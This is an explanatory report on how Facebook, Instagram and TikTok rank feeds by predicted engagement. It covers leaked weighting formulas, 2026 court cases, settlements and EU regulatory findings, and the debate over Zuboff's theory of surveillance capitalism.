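| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied these points by numbers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As a launch metric, MSI counted the interactions that a product change produced. In ranking, Facebook used the points as weights in the usual sum of predicted probabilities, then adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the person who posted.

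If people engage more with their friends' posts, the model can learn this without the adjustment for closeness. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan therefore infers that engineers added the adjustment to show people friends' posts even when other posts would get more immediate engagement, in the hope of keeping users satisfied for longer.

### What followed at Facebook

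Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had worked as a business decision. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts by close contacts more meaningful than posts by distant acquaintances. But many of the people Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

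That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

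BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the formula. But political parties in several countries reported something similar. In April 2019 Facebook's researchers cited an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". These are the parties' own explanations for their behaviour. A separate finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent is weaker evidence, because the period it covers began with the clashes over Catalan independence.

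Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the formula weighted heavily. The formula also included a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this term for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

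Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other posts. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the metric that staff had shown was rewarding harmful posts.

Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 that year, but the weight for comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that the cut made comments even more decisive, which would have helped posts that start arguments. He calls this a possibility, since few of the leaked documents date from after mid-2020. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president responsible for ranking, said the drawbacks of using engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

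### The weight of an angry face

Facebook introduced its reaction emojis partly because people were talking to each other less, and it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that one employee had asked whether this would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

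A proposal to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment that year, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like. It eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

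The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the claim that the old weights had promoted rage. It argued that "love" contributed far more points overall because it was 25 to 30 times as common as "angry", the least used reaction. The arithmetic is right, but, as with X's weights, total points don't determine the order of a feed. If angry reactions are rare overall but common on a few political posts, they can still push those posts up. The result of setting the weight to zero also suggests that angry reactions had an effect.

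Other corrections failed because some posts scored so high. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion. Facebook sometimes demoted a harmful post by halving its score, but half a billion points was still enough to reach the top of a feed. One employee described civic demotions not working as a "scary thought".

Facebook has objected more to being blamed than to the numbers. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some of them had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company was working to reduce the reach of posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

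### Meta's current description

On a page that was online in March 2026, Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes ranking the Facebook feed in the usual four steps of gathering, predicting, scoring and sorting. It uses thousands of signals to predict what a user will find most interesting, and also draws on surveys. Arcamona and colleagues mention one that asks people whether a post was worth their time. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* explains that pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the ranking scores of a video and similar ones.

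The steps Meta describes match those in the leaked documents. But Meta writes about what people find interesting, while the largest weights in the documents were on what people would do. Even a comment calling a post disgusting could have added as many as 30 points. We can't infer from the old numbers how Meta ranks posts now, and it has not published new ones.

The leaked files also show how much work went into defining a meaningful interaction. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a directory by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists memos on whether a sticker posted as a comment should count for less and on how to exclude bullying and excessive commenting from the MSI metric. In another memo, from May 2018, an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". Usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off, but the employee thought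 that ranking had also made friendship less meaningful. People could add contacts they hardly cared about, because the software would hide most of those contacts' posts.

### TikTok: the "Algo 101" formula

In 2021 the New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". An employee had leaked it out of concern that the app was pushing people towards sad content. Gizmodo couldn't obtain a copy, but a TikTok spokesperson confirmed to it that the document was authentic and said that the company had written it for less technical staff. The formula is:

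score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

E(playtime) is the expected playing time, and V is the value, or weight, of each outcome. In TikTok's own explanation, the terms for likes and comments are predictions about one viewer. Gizmodo took them to mean the number a video already has, much as people later misread X's weights. The document describes the equation as highly simplified, and the published version omits the values, so nobody outside TikTok can tell whether a comment counts as much as two seconds of viewing or two minutes.

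According to the Times, TikTok's "ultimate goal" in the document was to add daily active users, which it pursued through retention and time spent. The formula contains neither daily users nor retention, so staff have to look for values that bring people back.

The official description TikTok had online in June 2024 gives the same mechanics as the leaked formula but a longer list of predictions. The list includes whether the viewer will share the video, finish it, skip it, follow its author, tap its soundtrack or mark it "Not Interested". After ranking, the software replaces some videos that are too similar, such as those with the same sound. Further rules add videos from the viewer's region and exclude videos by anyone under 16. A shorter explanation by TikTok (2023), still online in June 2026, lists likes, shares, comments, followed accounts, captions, sounds and device settings among the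 factors.

TikTok's public description and the leaked document differ mainly on the system's aim. In the public description, TikTok promises "inspiring, enriching and joyful" experiences and doesn't mention daily users among its criteria for the system. TikTok also treats interaction and enjoyment as the same thing. It describes the score in one place as an estimate of how likely someone is to interact with a video and in another as the likelihood that they will enjoy it, but a person can watch a frightening video to the end without enjoying it.

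TikTok's control for such cases works only partly. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to get rid of a topic, but the topic dominated many of their test accounts' feeds again once the accounts stopped doing so. TikTok also offers tools for limiting screen time, but its leaders initially required that new ones reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent, according to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University comparison of internal documents with the companies' filings in the European Union. The European Commission lists the recommender among the features that concern it in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

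### Common features

All three companies score each item by predicting several actions a user might take, as X does. Narayanan thinks the platforms are far more alike than different, and that most of the differences follow from the product. YouTube can use watch time because it shows videos, while Facebook has more use for comments between friends. He doubts that companies would lose anything to competitors by being more open, since their engineers already present much of this work at conferences.

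People decide how much each prediction counts in the ranking, and their choices have often needed correcting. YouTube's click objective rewarded misleading thumbnails, and its watch-time objective counted time that viewers regretted the same as time they found useful. Facebook chose comments and reshares as signs of closeness between friends, but ended up promoting arguments between strangers. Each measure had seemed a reasonable proxy until publishers and creators adapted to it or staff looked more closely at what it selected.

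The companies have changed their measures of success less than their ranking formulas. Facebook rewrote its weights repeatedly between 2018 and 2020, but Hagey and Horwitz describe daily active people as the "all-important" metric. In TikTok's document, the ultimate goal is daily active users, and YouTube judges long-term value partly by whether viewers return. A company can therefore truthfully deny that it ranks posts to maximise time online, as Facebook could in 2018 when time spent fell, and still choose its weights by how many people return the next day.

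## What do internal documents, courts and regulators show about the companies' aims?

Internal documents that came out in lawsuits show that Meta has set goals for time spent and that TikTok weighed a safety feature against its ability to measure daily use. In 2026 two American juries ruled against Meta, one of them also against Google, and the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

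Much of the argument in these cases is about autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling, which aren't part of ranking. A chronological feed can scroll endlessly too. A document about notifications therefore isn't evidence of what raises a post's ranking score. Ranking does affect how well some of these features work, since autoplay keeps people watching only if the next video interests them.

### Meta's targets for time spent

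The Los Angeles trial was the first of three test cases over claims that Meta and Google deliberately designed Instagram and YouTube to addict and harm minors. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The owners of TikTok and Snapchat settled with her days before the trial.

On 18 February 2026 her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Mark Zuckerberg about his statement to Congress that he didn't give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spend on the app. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he said Meta had set such goals "earlier on", but that at some point he decided teams should focus on "utility and value instead".

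Lanier then showed jurors a list of "milestones" from 2022, which projected that average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. According to KQ2, he also showed a document in which Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that the short-video format Reels had "driven time to all-time highs". Mosseri's personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg answered that Meta was measuring its progress against competitors.

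The milestones could be forecasts rather than targets, since a company may expect people to use a product more as it improves. Mosseri's stretch goal is harder to explain this way, because he set it for himself as head of Instagram and measured it in time. The goal doesn't date from the company's early years, since Instagram only launched Reels widely in 2020.

Other documents concerned children. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes a 2020 document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back, and others with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age for an account is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context.

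This evidence is about the app as a whole. Lanier also presented an insider's description of the algorithm itself as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Zuckerberg rejected that description. The remark suggests how some staff saw the system, but it doesn't establish which actions the formula counted or how heavily it weighted them.

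### TikTok's documents on habits and safeguards

TikTok's internal files became public partly through lawsuits by American states. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that TikTok had determined that someone must watch 260 videos to form a habit. Investigators in Kentucky concluded from this that an average user was "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes, assuming about eight seconds per video, though a habit isn't necessarily an addiction. The figure still shows that TikTok had studied how its product changes people's behaviour over many videos, as well as how they react to each one.

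According to the Kentucky files, TikTok also altered its algorithm to show more people it considered beautiful, after an internal report found "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the main feed. If the state's account is right, staff overrode a selection based on viewers' predicted reactions. They may have expected better-looking people to keep viewers watching longer, or simply wanted a more glamorous app.

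The Jakarta Post (2024) quotes a TikTok project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". This fits the limit mentioned earlier, which allowed new screen-time tools to cut usage by at most 5 per cent. TikTok responded that the states' complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

A document that two US senators raised with TikTok in August 2026 provides more direct evidence about recommendation. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test* describe it. TikTok had a safeguard that broke up runs of harmful videos in people's feeds. It switched this off for 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people, and used them as a control group. Staff described the decision as a "delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to tell how the safeguard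 affected the number of daily active users.

The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State whose account received thousands of videos about sadness, loneliness and suicide. TikTok had selected him at random less than a month before he died by suicide. The company didn't respond to a request for comment on the senators' letter, but it had given Businessweek a statement for an investigation.

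Control groups are an ordinary part of A/B testing, and without one TikTok couldn't have known whether the safeguard worked. The document shows that the company left the safeguard off for millions of people because it wanted to know how many daily users it would lose by turning it on. The document doesn't show that anyone wanted the feed to upset people, and a single account can't establish what effect the videos had.

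### The case for the companies

Zuckerberg testified that time spent is a "proxy" for whether people find a service valuable. He argued that people will use something more if it is useful, and that noticing this is different from asking a team to increase the time people spend. He denied that Meta earns more the longer it keeps people scrolling. He said he didn't care about the next quarter and that a platform lasts only if people have a good experience on it. He added that teenagers bring in less than 1 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue.

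Facebook's record gives this argument some support. The company accepted a fall in time spent in 2018 and found that extra notifications reduced engagement in the long run. A company that wants to keep users for decades therefore has a commercial reason to avoid annoying or exhausting them. A newspaper that tracks how long people spend on its articles also isn't necessarily trying to make them read compulsively.

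Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. He then said it could be true but that he didn't think it applied to Meta. The main weakness in his defence is that time spent doesn't distinguish enjoyment from addiction. A woman who opens Instagram thirty times a day may enjoy it, or she may have spent a month trying to stop. Counting how many people return has the same problem, because people also return out of habit.

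Teenagers' share of revenue shows only what they are worth to Meta now. They could be worth far more later if people who join young are more likely to stay, as the 2020 document suggests. That gives Meta a possible motive for recruiting them, but a retention statistic doesn't prove that Meta acted on that motive.

### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found against both companies and awarded Kaley a total of $6 million (Fortune, 2026). Meta and Google had denied any scientific link between the design of their apps and her mental health problems, which they attributed largely to earlier causes, including a difficult home. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July; ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social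 media addiction* (2026) covers the second appeal.

The verdict is weak evidence of what recommender systems are designed to optimise, because jurors could hold a company liable for the combined effect of an app's features without deciding what its ranking formula was for. The documents about time targets were Meta's, so they aren't evidence of what YouTube asked its teams to achieve.

One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta under the state's consumer protection law. Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg what the company knew from internal research about young people's bad experiences (Lee, 2026). The jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another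 $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The case was about what Meta knew and concealed, so the verdict does not show that Meta aimed to cause the harm. Meta must also pay New Mexico $25 billion under an October ruling in a separate case about privacy on Facebook.

In a third trial, which began in Oakland on 18 August, state attorneys general accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. Lawyers questioned Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, about a document stating that Meta sometimes chooses not to comply with regulators and accepts a fine. Mosseri had testified for about an hour and was due to return on 26 August, but the two sides settled that day.

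Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps for users under 18, while denying all liability. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists the main changes, including a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m.

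According to PPC Land (2026), messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so the limit falls mainly on feeds and short videos. By late December 2026 Meta must also let teenagers choose a chronological feed, and offer them the choice every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer. California's list includes no change to what the ranked feed prioritises, so a teenager who keeps that feed could get the same posts in the same order, for two hours instead of four.

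The limit drops to one hour per app if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent terms, and about $5 billion of the payment depends partly on whether they do. "This framework will only work if all our peers join us", said C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer. His concern makes sense if teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram would open TikTok instead, and it fits Mosseri's goal of overtaking TikTok in time spent. This competition gives every company a reason to track closely how long people use its app, even if its executives would prefer another measure.

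### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, has two articles specifically about recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms, apart from small businesses, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why. They must also describe any options for changing these parameters. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them easily.

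Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular videos in a country could meet this requirement. Platforms don't have to make the option the default, whereas some other laws require a chronological default.

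These duties reveal little about a company's aims. A platform has to explain that viewing time matters to its ranking, but Article 27 doesn't mention numerical weights or the launch metrics staff use to choose them. This helps explain why Moehring and colleagues found no platform that disclosed how it judges its ranking teams. Neither article forbids ranking by predicted engagement.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

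The European Commission has instead relied on other parts of the Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for its addictive design. It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

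Similar findings against Meta followed on 10 July. The European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta had ignored how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. It wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", which implies that the current system is oriented towards engagement. The Commission examined internal data and documents first, but it hasn't published those documents alongside its findings, so outsiders can't check how it reached this view.

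On 6 November the Commission issued a second set of findings against TikTok, this time about its "For You" feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This objection would apply even to a feed without autoplay or endless scrolling. A separate investigation into similar "rabbit holes" on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

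| Case | Changes to recommendation | Changes to other features |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on TikTok, February | Adapt the recommender | Disable endless scrolling over time; add effective screen-time breaks |
| Commission on Meta, July | Make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default; add effective breaks |
| American states and Meta, August | Offer teenagers a chronological feed | Limit daily and night-time use; silence notifications at night and during school; hide like counts |

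The American terms are binding, but the Commission's three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it decides they did, it could fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary published on Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

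### What each kind of evidence can prove

A target for time spent is good evidence of an engagement goal, at least for the team and period it covered, but it doesn't prove that the company used the ranking formula to reach it. Instagram, for example, could increase time spent by launching a new format without changing any ranking weights. Internal experiments reveal more about ranking, because staff change one part of the feed and record which outcomes they care about. Testimony is useful mainly when executives admit something against their interest, as Zuckerberg did when he confirmed that Meta had once set goals for time spent.

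A jury decides whether a company is liable for harm or deception, and the Commission decides whether the company managed its risks as the law requires. A company could lose on either point even if it had tried to satisfy its users.

Showing that a company aimed to change people's tastes would take another kind of evidence. Suppose a man who likes chess videos starts watching for 46 minutes a day instead of 40. The company has met its target, but he may have spent the extra six minutes on more chess. To prove that it wanted to change his tastes, we would need something like a plan to turn chess viewers into fans of celebrity clips, with a measure of how many had switched. TikTok's figure of 260 videos is closer to such evidence than any target for minutes, because it describes a lasting change in the user. But that change is a habit of using TikTok, which could form around whatever the person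 already liked.

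## Is the real product a prediction of what people will do?

The internal documents from Meta and TikTok are mostly about how long people stay and how often they return. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, thinks these companies really want records of behaviour, which they use to predict what people will do next. They then sell the predictions to other businesses. She calls this surveillance capitalism. Her account fits advertising fairly well and the ranking of posts less well.

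### Zuboff's theory

In an article from the same year as her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) writes that Google at first used its search logs only to improve its search engine, so all the value in the data went back to the people who had produced it. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted profits, so Google also began using the logs to match advertisements to searches. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

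Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service **behavioural surplus**. *How Algorithms Became Capitalist* (Zhikharevich, 2021) repeats her examples, which include how people phrase and spell a query, how long they stay on a page and where they are. Companies use machine learning to turn this surplus into **prediction products**, calculations of what individuals and groups will do "now, soon, and later". They sell these in **behavioural futures markets**, where businesses in effect bet on what people will do. Zuboff (2020) names Google's clickthrough rate, the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it, as the first prediction product to succeed worldwide.

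In this theory, users are the source of the raw material, not the customers or the product. Zuboff argues in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of her book, that Google can truthfully deny selling personal data because it sells only the predictions it makes from the data. The more certain a prediction is, the less risk the buyer takes and the more Google can sell.

Competition then pushes companies to collect more data and, later, more kinds of data, such as a person's voice, gait or route to work. Finally they discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to "intervene at its source and shape it". Zuboff calls the methods for doing this economies of action. Her examples include a phrase inserted into someone's Facebook feed, a "buy" button that appears as a runner's endorphins rise, and a car engine that shuts down when an insurance payment is late. In the game Pokémon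 Go, restaurants and shops paid to have players led to their doors.

In these examples, a lender or insurer that can switch off a car is certain of the outcome because it controls the car, while a phrase in a feed can only change the odds that someone does something, and probably not by much.

### How an advertising auction uses predictions

Predictions bring in money most directly in advertising. When a platform has a space to fill, it usually holds an automatic auction. On Facebook and Instagram, the winner is roughly the advertiser with the highest total value:

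total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality

The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. The predicted action rate is the estimated probability that this viewer will take that action. The quality term raises or lowers the total based on factors such as how often people hide the advertisement.

Suppose a platform has one advertising space to fill for each of 1,000 viewers, 200 of whom have been watching piano tutorials. A shoe shop bids $2 per click, and 2 per cent of all viewers would click on its advertisement. A piano teacher bids $3 per click. Her advertisement would attract 4 per cent of the piano viewers but only 0.25 per cent of the others, an average of 1 per cent. The quality terms are zero, and for now the winner pays its full bid.

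| What the platform uses | Viewers | Shoe shop's total | Piano teacher's total | Expected clicks for the winner | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average click rates | All 1,000 | **4¢** | 3¢ | 20 | $40 |
| Viewing histories | 200 piano viewers | 4¢ | **12¢** | 8 | $24 |
| Viewing histories | 800 others | **4¢** | 0.75¢ | 16 | $32 |

If the platform uses only average click rates, the shoe shop wins every space and the platform earns $40. Using viewing histories raises its earnings by 40 per cent to $56, because it shows the piano advertisement only to people who might want lessons. If many people hid the piano advertisement and its quality term fell to −9 cents, its total for piano viewers would drop to 3 cents and the shoe shop would win those spaces too.

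In many auctions, the winner pays only as much as it needs to beat the runner-up. With just two advertisers, better prediction would reduce the platform's revenue under this rule. Using averages, the platform would earn $30 by charging the shoe shop $1.50 a click. Using histories, it would earn only $14, because neither advertiser has a serious rival for its own audience, so the teacher would pay $1 a click and the shoe shop 37.5 cents. If a second teacher and a second shoe shop bid almost as much as the first, the platform would earn nearly $56 again. Good predictions are therefore worth most to a platform with many advertisers competing for the same people.

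Even here, the platform doesn't give the teacher its predictions. She pays for clicks, so if the platform overestimates how many people will click, it has wasted the space and she owes nothing for it. The term "prediction product" fits better when an advertiser pays for each showing, because the advertiser then bears the risk that nobody responds.

### Does steering people make them easier to predict?

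The auction also lets us check the last step of Zuboff's theory. Suppose the platform could influence piano viewers so that 8 per cent of them clicked instead of 4 per cent. At the same price per click, it would earn twice as much. But each viewer would become harder to predict. Someone who guessed "no click" every time would be wrong about 4 viewers in 100 before the change and 8 in 100 after it. As long as most people ignore an advertisement, getting more of them to respond makes individual behaviour less certain. The platform therefore has a reason to steer people because it sells more clicks, not because they become easier to predict.

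Zuboff could reply that advertisers care about totals. With 1,000 piano viewers, the teacher could expect about 40 clicks, give or take 6, before the change, and about 80, give or take 9, afterwards. The second total is more certain relative to its size. But the teacher could get almost the same certainty by buying 2,000 showings at the old click rate, without changing anybody's behaviour.

Her argument works better where a customer pays for certainty. An insurer, for example, may earn more from drivers whose habits it can predict or control. Her claim has also spread beyond advertising. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) tested it on Amazon book ratings, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that feed algorithms can perform better by making users more predictable, regardless of what advertisers buy.

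### Why the feed is different

A platform uses a prediction that a woman will reply to a post about tea to decide whether to show her the post. If it chooses well, she may stay longer or come back sooner, which creates more space for advertisements. Advertisers buy that space and some of her attention, but nobody bids for the prediction itself. X's ranking score, as we have seen, has no revenue term.

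By Zuboff's own definition, data that a platform uses to choose posts isn't surplus, because it goes back into the service. But the platform can use the same data for advertising. If the woman spends ten seconds on a video about scales, the feed may show her more piano videos, and the advertising system may predict that she wants lessons. "Surplus" therefore describes a use of data rather than a separate collection of it, so it's hard to say how much of a platform's data is surplus.

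This overlap supports a weaker version of her view, in which the feed supplies data for advertising even though engagement decides the order of posts. In a stronger version, platforms would choose posts for what people's reactions reveal about them. The ranking formulas that X published and that employees leaked from Facebook and TikTok contain no term for this. The closest practice is exploration, or showing a user something unfamiliar to find out whether she likes it. Arvind Narayanan notes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that TikTok does a lot of this, and that exploration may also give people new interests. But even a platform without advertising would want to know what its users like.

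### Is surveillance capitalism a new kind of capitalism?

The critic Evgeny Morozov, who reviewed Zuboff's book for The Baffler in 2019, accepts that companies funded by advertising have an incentive to collect ever more data, and that this does harm. He objects to treating it as a new economic logic. He argues that Zuboff explains how behavioural surplus produces value but not how the rest of the digital economy does. Without that account, he thinks, she can't show that surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives.

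Morozov also thinks Zuboff focuses too much on individual firms and too little on capitalism as a relationship between capital and labour, or between companies and states. This affects her remedies, because if the problem is firms that modify behaviour through data, then a company like Apple, which sells expensive devices that offer some privacy, looks like part of the solution. Morozov asks why steering people with data should be worse than steering them with money, as when someone takes a second job to pay the rent.

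Morozov makes a similar case against other theories in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, where he complains that writers on the left seem unable to explain today's capitalism without "the moral language of corruption and perversion". The economist Cédric Durand, who disagrees with him in *Where is digital technology taking us*, summarises his view as being that big technology companies behave like ordinary capitalist firms. If that is right, prediction is one of several ways to make money, and a company would give it up for anything more profitable.

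Zuboff has a partial answer. Her article states that competition, profit maximisation, productivity and growth continue under surveillance capitalism, which adds new pressures to them. She also concedes that advertisers have always tried to shape behaviour, but she thinks it is new that machines can watch people continuously, act on what they find and measure the result. A newspaper in 1970 could also sell its readers' attention to a shoe shop, but it couldn't see which readers looked at the advertisement and try a different one on the rest.

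That is a real difference in method. For recommender systems, it matters less whether it amounts to a new kind of capitalism, because both writers expect companies to choose whatever objective is profitable.

### Monopoly or persuasion?

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm about the power of these companies but thinks she is wrong about its source. In a summary of his reply to her, published by Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that technology companies have used data to build a "mind-control ray", which he says gives them far too much credit. He argues that if the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people will believe it without being persuaded, because they look everything up there.

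Doctorow's *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* separates four things people call persuasion: segmenting, deception, domination and bypassing our rational faculties. Segmenting means finding people who are already likely to respond, as a piano teacher's advertisement does. Only bypassing our rational faculties comes close to mind control. The distinction is useful because any of the four can raise a company's sales, so a rise in sales doesn't by itself show that anyone's wishes have changed.

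Doctorow's main evidence of control comes from lock-in. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state. He also argues that when four or five companies dominate an industry, they can easily agree on the policies they want and afford to lobby for them. His remedy is to enforce competition law.

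Zuboff had anticipated this objection. In a passage that Zhikharevich quotes, she writes that even when the companies are monopolies, existing categories "fall short" in identifying what is new about them. She could reply that if Facebook were broken into five companies, all five would still sell targeted advertisements and need data, and they might even compete harder for it. Doctorow could answer that users would then be able to leave for a service that collected less.

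The security writer Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, thinks the problem is both surveillance and monopoly. That seems right insofar as the two arguments explain different things. Platforms use data to pick an advertisement for a particular viewer, and market power helps explain why she stays even if she dislikes the service. Zuboff and Doctorow have not changed their positions. Zuboff (2026), in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, calls for abolishing these business practices, as societies did with child labour and slavery. According to Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, Doctorow still wants people to be angry about monopoly.

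### How accurate are the predictions?

Narayanan objects that people are "just not that predictable". He points to the low engagement rates mentioned earlier, and clicks on advertisements are rarer still. He also cites a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a post, using its content and information about its author. The best model explained no more than half of the variation. It did hardly better than a model that used only facts about the author, such as the number of followers and how earlier tweets had done. This means it could barely predict which of a given author's tweets would succeed.

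That test is ten years old, and a model like X's Phoenix has a much longer record of each user's actions. The test also concerned a tweet's total reach, which depends on chains of people passing it on and is probably harder to predict than one person's reaction. Low engagement rates are also weak evidence of poor prediction. If a man never presses "like", a model that gives a zero probability of him liking a post is perfectly accurate, even though his engagement rate is zero.

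A platform can profit from predictions that are wrong about most individuals. In the auction example, 192 of the 200 piano viewers ignored the piano advertisement, but the platform's income rose by 40 per cent when winners paid their bids. Its predictions only had to be accurate for the group, meaning that about 4 in 100 people clicked when it gave a probability of 4 per cent. Narayanan agrees that recommendation algorithms are accurate in aggregate, and he thinks this is the source of their power.

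This is also the best reply open to Zuboff, since her definition of prediction products covers groups as well as individuals. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said his company's methods could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent" of them. For a chain with ten million customers, that would be half a million people. But he was describing his own work, and the quotation includes no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done the same anyway. A 5 per cent effect also falls well short of the "guaranteed outcomes" that she says elsewhere the business is moving towards.

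Narayanan adds a reason to doubt that anyone designs this influence in detail. Platforms employ psychologists, but he says that little of their knowledge goes into the recommendation algorithms, which mainly find patterns in behaviour. Advertisements featuring earwax and toenail fungus spread this way. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software records a success, but it doesn't record everyone else's disgust.

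### What is personal data worth to advertisers?

Tim Hwang, who used to work on policy at Google, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that targeted advertising works much less well than its sellers claim. He compares the market to American mortgages before 2008. Buyers can't easily see what they are getting, many people ignore or block ads, and some of the clicks come from bots. If he is right, advertisers are overpaying for predictions, and the platforms' income could fall sharply once advertisers notice.

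A person who is likely to click on an advertisement may also be likely to buy without it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied this at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, almost all of the lost visitors arrived through the free search results. The paid clicks had been worth almost nothing to eBay, even though a model could have predicted them very accurately.

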